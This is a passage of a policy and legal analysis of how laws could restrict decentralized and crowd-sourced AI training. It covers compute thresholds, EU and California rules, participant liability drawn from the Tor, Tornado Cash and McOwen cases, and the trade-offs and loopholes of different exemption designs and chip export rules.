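Scher and colleagues do not like restricting research, but they argue that no limit on computation would last without it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes C operations to train today would take, after t years,

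C / 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, enough to reach the ban, would take only 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without reporting it. To offer the same protection, the cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three, when regulators would have to inspect gaming computers.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less hardware, and regulators might have little warning of it.

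This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed threshold for long. It supports the category on better training methods more than the category on decentralized training, because DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce communication but not computation. In Rahman's simulations, scattered training is usually less efficient than training in one place. The case for restricting these methods is that they make the computation harder to find.

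That case is weaker than it would have been before 2023, because the basic methods are public. Rahman estimates that a developer could already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP on unregistered hardware costing $1.6 million. Article VIII could slow further improvements, which matter most for much larger runs, but people would still have what they have already downloaded.

Scher and colleagues hope that the restriction can do "negligible collateral damage" outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. That hope covers hospitals that use federated learning, but not the researchers who develop its methods, since they work within AI. Whether the damage to hospitals would be negligible depends on how the research division treated general improvements to federated learning, and the draft gives the division a lot of freedom to decide.

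Enforcement would also be harder among open-source developers than among large companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could plausibly track. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A graduate student who improves a training library could belong to either group, depending on how the rule defined restricted work.

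### Research and open-source exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates models mainly at release. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market. A university can therefore train a large model for its own experiments without taking on the duties of a general-purpose model provider.

The second of these exemptions ends when the model goes on the market. A free download can count as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. Covenant AI's release would probably count, because it is a company with an interest in promoting its network. Hobbyists giving away a model would have a better argument that they had never placed it on the market.

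Crowd training makes the moment of release harder to identify. At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B, and each one needed a complete copy of the unfinished model. The Act has no provision on whether giving strangers a copy for training counts as making the model available. Treating this sharing as development would fit the purpose of the exemption, as long as the participants used their copies only for training.

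Once a general-purpose model is on the market, an open-source release lightens the provider's duties without removing them all:

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Open-source provider |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

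To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a license limited to research or noncommercial use does not qualify, and neither does a model that users must pay for. Covenant AI published its model under the Apache License, which allows all of these uses. Its participants received rewards, but users did not have to pay, so the rewards should not count as selling the model.

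A provider loses the relief from the first two duties if the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Publishing the weights does not restore the relief, because legislators reasoned that making a dangerous model publicly available does not make it safer.

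Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider in a joint project is usually the coordinator, though it can also be the whole consortium. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B fit this rule well because each has a company behind it. The rule would be hard to apply to a network with no coordinator, where the only identifiable people might be those who wrote the software or uploaded the finished model.

People who modify an open model can also become providers. Under the Commission's guideline, this happens when they use more than a third of the original training compute, which would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. The MIRI draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. Most open-source developers use far less than either amount, so their ordinary work would not make them providers under the EU rule.

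### California's fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Many open-source developers thought it would end the release of powerful models.

The shutdown duty caused the most concern. An early version covered all copies and derivatives of a model, and it was unclear whether this included copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer could not shut down. Academics feared that companies such as Meta would stop releasing models rather than take the risk, leaving universities without systems to study. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. Others, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,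 supported the bill.

Legislators responded with several amendments:

- The shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.
- The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million.
- Someone who fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million did not become responsible for it as a developer.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard than the original "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

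The amendments addressed the most direct objections. No university was likely to spend $100 million on a training run, and Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open model of the time, had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was below the compute threshold. The indirect fear was harder to address, because the next generation of open models might have exceeded that threshold, and their developers could still have been liable for what others did with them.

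Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. Open source was not his main reason. Since the bill never became law, nobody knows whether companies would have stopped publishing their models.

A year later, California's SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but dropped the shutdown duty and the mandatory audits. Rahman writes that, besides its transparency and incident-reporting duties, the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million. The most demanding disclosure duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. None of these rules would apply to Covenant-72B unless it had used about 200 times as much training compute.

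For open-source projects, the change in duties mattered more than the threshold. A group that publishes its weights can describe its tests and report an accident, but it cannot promise to control every copy.

### Pooled training and the missing off switch

One of the two main benefits that supporters expect from decentralized training is access to private data. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, car sensor readings and security-camera footage, which owners might let a model learn from if they could do so without handing it over. Such models could suit local needs better, and countries could cooperate without sending data abroad.

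Federated learning has already made private data from keyboards and medical scans usable for training, but the crowd-trained language models have not shown this benefit. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both trained on public datasets, so stopping runs like these would not give up any benefit from private data today, though a ban on research into the methods could prevent one later.

The second benefit is less concentrated power. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that open-source developers need far more computing power to compete with the largest companies, and that pooling hardware could provide it. They point to Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to drawing more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. Bitcoin's growth shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware, but mining moved from home computers to industrial sites as the network grew, so the comparison is weak evidence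 that ownership would stay widely spread.

Covenant-72B already shows some of the same tendency. Participants needed a server costing several hundred thousand dollars, and at most 20 could contribute to each round. This spread control over training from one company to a few dozen hardware owners, overseen by a single validator. The public gained more from the finished model, which anyone can use for free, than from the way it was trained. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects make.

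One objection to such a model, despite these benefits, is that nobody could switch it off. Developers cannot recall copies of a model once they publish its weights, but this is equally true of an open model trained in a single data center. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model for many users still takes specialized hardware, most of it in large facilities where authorities can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network would remove that option, because its members could train or run a model together without an operator whom authorities could order to stop.

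No training project has reached that point. Petals gives an idea of the equivalent for finished models. It generates up to six tokens per second for one user of Llama 2 (70B), which is fast enough for a chat but far too slow for a mass service. The objection is therefore mainly about what these networks could become.

A regulator could act on it without banning crowd training. The amended SB 1047 suggests one approach, which is to require the coordinator of a large run to be able to stop whatever it controls. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI could probably have met that requirement with little difficulty. A project with no coordinator could not meet it, so the rule would effectively ban fully peer-to-peer training above the chosen threshold. The requirement would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

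Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized AI by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do, and take no position on whether it is good or bad overall. By that test, Covenant-72B added very little risk, because in 2026 anyone could download far more capable open models. This assessment would change if crowd-trained models caught up with the best systems, or if companies stopped publishing their models and decentralized training became the main source of powerful open ones.

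## Volunteers, hosts and maintainers under network liability

Unlike Covenant AI, most people who help a network compute cannot end a training run, but network liability could still make them legally responsible for the result. No government has adopted such a rule for AI training, so the best evidence about its effects comes from legal cases over volunteer computing, anonymous browsing and cryptocurrency software.

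### Five roles in one computation

Projects that run on scattered machines involve five roles, although one person or organization may fill several. On BOINC, for example, a researcher sets the task, an operator runs the project server that hands out the jobs, and a separate team maintains the client software. The computers belong to volunteers, or to a college or company that lets people run the client on its machines.

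| Role | What they usually know | What they can stop | Likely response to liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task setter | Purpose and planned size | The project, if the coordinator cooperates | Take legal advice, or hide |
| Coordinator | Size, progress and participants' accounts | The run | Screen tasks and check identities |
| Software maintainer | How the code works, but not who runs it | Future versions, not downloaded copies | Restrict the license or stop publishing |
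| Host institution | User accounts and running times | Any job on its own machines | Ban outside projects |
| Volunteer | The project's name and description | Their own computer | Uninstall the software |

The last column is a prediction. The entries in the middle columns also vary within a role. A Covenant-72B participant whose work the validator accepted supplied about 6 percent of an average round and held a complete copy of the model, while a BOINC volunteer is one of thousands and sees only small, separate jobs. A statute that made every "contributor" liable would treat the two alike.

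### David McOwen and the college's computers

The best-known prosecution in volunteer computing was over permission to use the machines. David McOwen, a technician at DeKalb Tech, a state college in Georgia, installed distributed.net's client on many of the college's computers. The project pooled idle processors to search for encryption keys in public code-breaking contests. McOwen faced up to 15 years in prison and a claim for $415,000, according to Internet-based Distributed Computing Projects' *Distributed Computing Project Politics*.

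By December 2001 the state had backed away from that figure. In a news report reposted on the Information Security News mailing list, the attorney general's spokesman said written guidelines forbade McOwen from downloading unauthorized software. McOwen said college officials had given him permission, and his lawyer had not seen any such guidelines.

McOwen pleaded guilty the next month to seven counts of computer trespass and one of computer theft, all felonies (Georgia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case*, 2002). The judge sentenced him to a year of probation on each count, 80 hours of community service away from computers, and $2,100 in restitution, half a percent of the original claim.

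Georgia prosecuted McOwen for using the college's machines without authority. The charge did not depend on what distributed.net was calculating, so the case is no precedent for holding volunteers responsible for a network's results. It does show the danger of volunteering somebody else's hardware. The volunteer-computing site now urges readers to get permission first, preferably in writing, which a college can provide with little effort.

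### Tor relays and other people's traffic

Tor is a network for anonymous browsing. It passes encrypted traffic through several volunteers' computers, called relays, before the traffic reaches a website. The website receives only the address of the last one, the exit relay. Police who trace a crime to that address therefore find a volunteer who did not send the traffic and does not know who did.

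In 2011 US immigration agents searched the home of Nolan King, who ran a Tor exit relay, and seized six hard drives, according to *Why IP Addresses Alone Don't Identify Criminals* (2011) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Seattle police raided another operator's home by mistake in 2016. In 2017 Russian police arrested an exit operator over posts that had passed through his relay, LWN's *Tor exit node operator arrested in Russia* reported. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year.

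EFF's *The Tor Challenge* says the group knows of no one convicted for running a relay. In a 2014 case that comes close, a court in Graz, Austria, gave William Weber, a 22-year-old exit operator, a three-month sentence with three years' probation for aiding the distribution of child abuse images. husovec.eu's *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator* (2014) explains that running the relay would not have been enough to convict him, because Austrian law required at least indirect intent. The court relied on chat messages in which Weber offered to host such images and recommended Tor for this. He said the messages were quoted out of context but, because of the cost, did not appeal. This account rests on press reports from the days after the verdict, before the court had issued a written judgment.

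Volunteers in a training network would face less risk of mistaken identity than relay operators, because a relay sends strangers' traffic to websites anywhere, while a BOINC client exchanges data only with its project's servers. The risk would grow if regulators watched for machines that exchange model updates, because an IP address would again be the first evidence against its owner. As King's case shows, an innocent host can lose equipment well before any court considers liability.

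### Tornado Cash and software that others run

Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Users deposit coins in a shared pool and withdraw them to a different address, which breaks the visible link between the deposit and the withdrawal. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and nobody can change or remove the main ones. Thieves used the pools heavily. Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov created the software, and courts in two countries have had to decide how far they were responsible for it.

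| Case | Decision | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Pertsev, Netherlands | Guilty of money laundering, May 2024; five years and four months in prison | Released in early 2025 to prepare an appeal; no hearing date by mid-2026 |
| Storm, United States | Guilty in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business; no verdict on two other charges | Asked the judge in September 2025 to overturn the verdict |
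| *Van Loon*, United States | Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable contracts, November 2024 | Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025 |

Pertsev argued that users were responsible for abuse and that he had no technical means of preventing it. The Dutch court rejected both points, according to Rechtspraak's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). The court found that the software worked as its creators had designed it, and that if Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, "he should have built it in". It also found that he knew what was happening, because he took part in chat groups that discussed the thefts. The court added that handing control to a decentralized organization later did not end his responsibility, according to the judgment as quoted in heise's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*.

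*Tornado Cash*, a commentary by the Dutch defense practice Hertoghs advocaten, objects that the judgment leaves open what a developer must know, and when. A developer who learns of abuse after releasing unchangeable code can no longer act on that knowledge. Pertsev's lawyer will make a related argument on appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralized finance, reports hopes for a hearing in 2027.

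The American prosecutors relied more on what Storm did after the launch. According to their announcement, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profit, while Storm knew of specific thefts. The jury convicted him on one count. According to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025), the jurors could not agree on the more serious money-laundering and sanctions charges, which left prosecutors free to try him again on both.

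In *Van Loon*, a federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the same unchangeable code. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, explains that the sanctions law covered property, and the court held that nobody can own a program if nobody can exclude others from using it. The two courts answered different questions, one about a maker's guilt and the other about the reach of a sanctions statute. Together, though, their rulings show that removing the ability to shut a program down can increase its designer's responsibility while leaving the authorities with nothing to seize.

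American policy has since moved toward a test of intent and control. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) notes that prosecutors would bring criminal charges for regulatory violations only if the defendant knew of the legal requirement and willfully broke it. A later administration can reverse this policy.

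The U.S. Senate's *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* would make part of it permanent. Under the bill, developers who lack the "unilateral and independent ability" to control users' transactions would not count as money transmitters merely because they publish software or maintain infrastructure. The Senate's *Clarity Act*, a broader cryptocurrency bill, has a section with the same title. Congress had not passed that bill by August, when Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* (2026) described a "limited path" to passage in September.

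### Protection for carriers and hosts

Internet companies could not operate if they were liable for every message they carried. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore protects a "mere conduit" that does not start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents. It also protects a company that stores material for customers, as long as the company does not know the material is illegal or acts quickly to remove it once it knows. Neither protection covers a company that deliberately works with a customer to break the law. Lawyers discussed the same limit in Weber's case under the older EU directive.

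In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, but it doesn't block federal criminal charges. A separate law protects carriers and hosts from damages for users' copyright infringement if they cut off repeat infringers. Hosts must also respond to complaints to keep this protection.

| Protection | A machine that trains a model | A server that stores model updates |
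|---|---|---|
| EU, carrying | Poor fit, because training changes the information | Poor fit, because storage is more than transmission |
| EU, storing | Doubtful, because the law covers stored information | Good fit until the owner learns of illegal use |
| US, Section 230 | Poor fit, because training is not publishing | Partial fit, with no protection from federal crimes |
| US, copyright | Copyright claims only | Copyright claims only |

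A volunteer's computer receives weights and returns different ones, so it can't meet the condition that a conduit leave contents unchanged. The Covenant-72B validator is even less like a conduit, because it chooses which contributions to keep. Cloudflare, which stored that project's uploads, has the clearest case for protection. The EU law also covers only services normally provided for payment, and a volunteer who donates processor time may not be offering one.

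More fundamentally, these laws are a poor fit because they deal with illegal content that a host can recognize and delete, such as a stolen film. A share of a training run contains nothing illegal by itself, and becomes part of an offense only when the total across all machines passes a threshold. Legislators who wanted to protect people who lend computing power would have to write a new provision, though it could keep the existing requirement to act promptly after gaining knowledge.

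### The open-source steward rule

Maintainers may have a different form of protection under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which sets security duties for software and connected devices. Most of these duties fall on manufacturers, but the act sets lighter duties for an "open-source software steward". A steward is an organization, not an individual, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A typical example is a foundation that maintains a widely used library.

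A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and, as far as it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. Individuals who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for have no duties under the act. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, while the article on stewards applies from December 2027.

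The category wouldn't protect a maintainer from network liability, because the act is about whether software is secure, and a secure federated-learning library can still be used for a banned training run. The category could still serve as a model for an AI rule that asks maintainers to publish a policy on misuse and answer regulators' questions, without making them responsible for every user.

It would also leave gaps. BOINC serves mostly noncommercial science, so the group behind it may not be a steward under the present definition. A company that publishes an open library and sells products based on it may be a manufacturer for those products and a steward for the library. This could apply to Flower Labs, the startup behind the Flower library.

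### Who is responsible for a federation's model

Hospitals in a federation build a model together, so it is difficult to identify one responsible party. The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, and a developer can become a provider without selling anything if it puts an AI system into service under its own name. For high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, the provider must also use suitable training data and examine it for errors and bias.

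In *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) find that the server and the participants naturally share legal responsibility because both influence the model. They set out ways to shift more of it to the server's operator, but point to technical problems that researchers must solve first. Because federated learning leaves records with the participants, the coordinator would have to vouch for data it can't see. In the brain-tumor project, the organizers discovered one hospital's faulty markings only after training.

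Under a contract, each hospital could run agreed checks on its own records and certify the results, while the coordinator keeps the technical documents and tests the finished model. But the contract cannot determine who counts as the provider. A hospital that puts the model into service under its own name could take on the provider's duties for that system, even if a university ran the server.

Data protection law handles shared responsibility more explicitly. Under the GDPR, organizations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers, and a patient can claim full compensation from any of them that is responsible for the damage. In *Fashion ID* (2019), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook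 then did with it. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be responsible for its own part in training but not for a later use that it neither chose nor controlled.

### The case for making someone answer

Supporters of network liability can argue that if regulators can't find a training run on scattered hardware, they need participants to refuse or report it, and the threat of liability gives participants a reason to do so. They can also argue that victims need someone to compensate them, because the person who set the task may be anonymous or have no money, and a network with no coordinator has no owner to sue. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that such networks would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall, but anyone a network harmed would still need a remedy.

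In his influential book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In a training network, that is usually the coordinator, who knows the size of the run and can end it. Volunteers are a poor choice because they can't check the run's total size, and most could never pay for a serious harm.

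A participant's liability also depends on how a court divides the damages. If a network caused a $1 million loss and a court divided it equally, each of BOINC's 25,314 volunteers would owe about $40, while each hospital in a federation of 20 would owe $50,000. But if the victim could collect the whole sum from any participant, it would make sense to sue the hospital with the best insurance, even if it played only a small part, so that hospital's lawyers would probably advise it not to join.

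The EU's new Product Liability Directive already meets some of the demand for compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it was not careless. Open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for that product. The directive does not make anyone liable for contributing to a banned training run that has injured nobody.

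### Testing a knowledge-and-control standard

A narrower rule would hold people liable only if they knew a run was prohibited, or deliberately avoided finding out, and still kept contributing or failed to stop what they controlled. This would spare ordinary volunteers while keeping the organizers of an illegal run liable. It would also be consistent with the US Supreme Court's approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew in general that terrorists used their platforms.

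Pertsev's case is the hardest test for a standard that looks only at present control. He knew about the abuse but couldn't stop the contracts, so the standard would excuse him for them. Someone planning an illegal training run could then escape liability by giving up the ability to stop it in advance. The Dutch court avoided this by holding the makers responsible for choosing that design. Applied broadly, however, that reasoning would make every library maintainer liable, because nobody can recall software that others have downloaded. A better rule would also consider the design's purpose, so that a developer who removes the means of stopping a particular run, knowing that the run is illegal, remains responsible.

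The word "unilateral" in the Senate bill creates a similar problem. If stopping a run requires two organizers to agree, neither has unilateral control. An AI rule would need to cover joint control as well.

A knowledge test can also discourage hosts from keeping records. A university that totals its users' GPU-hours might learn something that makes it liable, a risk it could avoid by keeping no records. Under the Digital Services Act, online services don't lose their liability protection just because they look for illegal content in good faith. A computing rule would need the same assurance, along with a duty to keep basic records.

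Formal notices could settle most disputes about what participants knew. A regulator would name the run, give its reasons and set a deadline, and anyone who received the notice and continued past the deadline could be liable. Tor operators already receive complaints meant for other people, and the EFF offers them a sample reply to copyright notices. A mistaken notice could do more damage to a volunteer project, because thousands of people might leave before the project could respond, so the coordinator would need a quick way to appeal.

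### What liability has deterred so far

Even a narrow standard can drive away cautious hosts. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution and reduced websites' protection from some related claims. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote, saying that it couldn't risk its other services. Three years later, the US Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. This case shows how a host actually responded, though its business was very different from AI training.

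After the Treasury announced sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts. This went further than the sanctions required, but their scope was unclear at the time. GitHub restored the code in September, after the Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully copy, discuss and teach it.

The evidence for predictions about developers is weaker. At the event that the DeFi Education Fund describes, a lawyer for the blockchain company Aztec Labs said that legal uncertainty would drive founders out of the Netherlands and the EU. The speakers had an interest in the appeal and gave no count of people who had left. Nobody has measured the effect of McOwen's prosecution either. Volunteer computing was still large in 2018, so the case did not end it, but colleges may have banned the software without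 announcing it.

### Four bystanders under the narrower standard

A **BOINC volunteer** would face little legal risk if liability depended on knowledge and control. The project's name and description don't reveal an illegal purpose, and running one computer gives no control over the project. A volunteer who continued after a valid notice could be liable, ideally only for their own share. Under strict liability, volunteers could be liable even without knowing of the illegal purpose, and someone who receives no payment has little reason to accept even a small legal risk. Under either rule, volunteers need permission to use an employer's machines.

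A **university IT department** would have more responsibility, since it can see running times and cancel jobs. It could reasonably be required to examine projects that approach a compute threshold and to act on notices, but not to judge every program. For volunteer computing on office machines, a short written policy would protect staff from McOwen's problem. If the law made the university liable regardless of what it knew, its easiest response would be to ban all outside projects.

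A hospital in a federation knows its own records and the size of the shared model, and can withdraw at any time. It can't see the other hospitals' data or confirm how much they computed. It should therefore be liable for its own data and for continuing after it learns that a run is illegal, while the coordinator is liable for the run's total compute. The federation's contract should let every hospital see the running total and leave without penalty.

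The **maintainer of a federated-learning library** usually knows nothing about individual runs and can't stop them. Publishing a general tool should not create liability, even if the maintainer knows somebody may misuse it. The AI Act makes a similar exception. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, but publishers of open-source tools don't have to. A maintainer who also runs a coordination server would have a coordinator's duties as well. The developers of Petals, for instance, publish software and support a public network on which people run it, so they would have a maintainer's duties for the code and a coordinator's duties for whatever part of the network they control.

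## Exemption designs compared, and how each could be abused

Even when the law protects participants from liability, their project may have to register, admit inspectors or give up its hardware. Only an exemption removes those duties. Legislators could exempt volunteers, phone makers, hospitals, universities and open-source projects in at least seven ways. These designs differ mainly in what a regulator has to find out, and each can be abused in its own way.

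### Size floors and hardware limits

A **size floor** exempts every training run below a set number of FLOP. Keyboard and medical imaging models take thousands of times less compute to train than the lowest proposed threshold, so a rough estimate would show that they qualify. The regulator has to check either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and their running time.

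The floor has to count only the computation used for training. At its October 2025 speed, Folding@home performs 10²² FLOP in nine days, so a floor that counted all computation would exempt federated learning for keyboards but not Folding@home's protein simulations.

The typical abuse is splitting, in which a developer uses low-communication training to present one large run as several small ones, under different names or at different hosts.

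A **hardware limit** counts only certain chips, such as those with high-bandwidth memory. It would exempt nearly all volunteers and households without paperwork, and officials could check whether a chip counts from its specifications. It would do little for a university with data-center GPUs. A developer could abuse the limit by switching to chips that don't count. Rahman points out that newer methods can combine different kinds of chips in one run, so a developer could also add uncounted chips to registered ones.

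### Purposes, institutions and lists

A **purpose exemption**, like the MIRI draft's exception for medical technology, seems well suited to hospitals. But a regulator can't tell from chips and code why someone is training a model, so it has to examine data and documents, and researchers have to explain unfinished work. A developer could abuse the exemption by lying about the purpose of its training.

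A project's purpose is also a poor guide to its danger. The 2023 US executive order required reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Rahman notes that the threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. An exemption for "biomedical research" could have covered the models that the order treated most strictly.

An **institutional exemption** for universities and accredited hospitals is easy to administer, because the regulator only has to confirm an organization's legal status. But it excludes the hobbyist who runs a BOINC project and the volunteers who build a keyboard for a minority language. A company could abuse it by funding a university laboratory and keeping the resulting model. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check who funds each project and who controls the result, so the exemption would no longer be easy to administer.

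Under a **register of approved projects**, officials examine a project's work before exempting it. Established projects have to do some paperwork, and new ones are delayed. A project can change its work after approval, so the regulator has to keep checking. A register would be especially awkward for universities, since a single campus cluster can handle hundreds of GPU jobs a day.

### Attested software and protected participants

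An exemption for **attested software** would suit Google's keyboard better than projects that run on gaming graphics cards. The regulator would have to read the program, check the attestation and trust the hardware. A developer could abuse the exemption by running approved software on attested machines and doing prohibited work on other machines.

**Participant protection** uses a knowledge-and-control standard for liability to exempt participants but not the training run. They don't have to do anything until they receive a notice, but a court or regulator has to establish afterward what they knew. An organizer could exploit this by telling contributors as little as possible.

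| Design | Volunteers | Phones | Hospitals | Universities | Open-source projects | Main misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size floor on training | Spared | Spared | Imaging spared, large language models not | Nearly all spared | Small models and most fine-tuning spared | Splitting |
| Hardware limit | Nearly all spared | Spared | Depends on their chips | Most shared clusters not spared | Home-computer projects spared | Substitution |
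| Purpose exemption | Spared if the law lists science | Probably not spared | Medical projects spared | Unclear for AI research | Rarely spared | False label |
| Institutional exemption | Only projects with an approved host | Not spared | Spared | Spared | Informal groups not spared | Front institution |
| Register of projects | New projects wait | Easy for large companies | Slow when members change | Too many projects | Hard without a coordinator | Changed workload |
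| Attested software | Most can't qualify | Large companies qualify | Possible with suitable servers | Costly on shared clusters | Hard on gaming cards | Work on other machines |
| Participant protection | Protects volunteers | Protects phone owners | Protects members, not the coordinator | Protects hosts | Protects maintainers, not organizers | Chosen ignorance |

The size floor is the only design that exempts most of each group's current work without requiring regulators to check who is doing it or why. It also resembles the only exemption for universities and hospitals that a government has written into a rule on AI chips.

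### The small-order exception in the US Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which expanded the license requirement for exporting advanced AI chips to cover every country. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced no limit. Elsewhere, except in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, small orders needed no license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, set the limit for small orders at a TPP of 26.9 million per buyer per year. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 106 times the cluster limit in the MIRI draft. The exception worked as follows:

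1. The buyer certified that it had not reached the limit that year and that the new order would not take it over.
2. The exporter sent this certificate to the bureau within 30 days of the shipment.
3. The exporter also notified the bureau of shipments that together exceeded 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.
4. The buyer told the bureau when it reached the annual limit.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified the exception for chip orders below the limit by saying that most orders were that small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations with "clearly innocuous purposes". The White House did not publish the number of such orders. Although it justified the exception by purpose, a buyer did not have to be a university or prove that its work was harmless to qualify.

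The limit was generous enough for academic research. Argonne's Polaris, the largest of the university and laboratory examples, is about as fast as 700 H100s. But 1,700 H100s at 50 percent utilization would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, reaching the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security, however, described the limit as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". Whether an exemption is small therefore depends on what the rule is meant to prevent.

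The exception could also have excluded some of the institutions it was meant to help, because it did not cover sales through distributors. A hospital that buys its servers from a local reseller would have had to order directly from an exporter or wait for a license. Larger buyers could apply for trusted status, which allowed many more chips, but its strict security requirements and what the bureau called an intensive application process would have suited a cloud company better than a hospital.

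### The smuggling objection

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the Diffusion Rule but wanted a lower limit on exempt orders. Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls* reports that the company was concerned the limit could create loopholes for smuggling. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* points out that the 1,700 H100s allowed under the limit cost roughly $40 million, and that Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in other countries.

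The rule's design partly supports this objection. The limit applied to each owner, so several companies could each have ordered up to it. According to the White House, small orders also did not count toward the limits on how many chips each country could receive. Nothing capped the combined total of exempt orders. The requirement to count purchases from all exporters would have caught a buyer who used one name with several sellers, but not shell companies with separate names.

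Anthropic warned in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that delaying the whole rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it had a commercial interest in strict controls. The comment's examples also concern smuggling in general, since the exception had no track record yet.

The exception was never really tested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later clarified that it was still enforcing the older license requirement for companies headquartered in China. *New BIS License Type C75* shows that exporters had already received a separate filing code for small orders, which would have helped officials count them. Without enforcement, there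 is no evidence of how many hospitals the exception would have helped or how many smugglers would have used it.

### Restricted chips at Chinese universities

There is better evidence that universities can obtain chips they are not supposed to have. For *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* (January 2024), Reuters examined Chinese purchasing records and found that Tsinghua University had bought about 80 Nvidia A100s since the US restricted exports of the chip in 2022. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six to train a deep-learning model, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one. The US had already restricted exports to the last two universities over alleged military ties.

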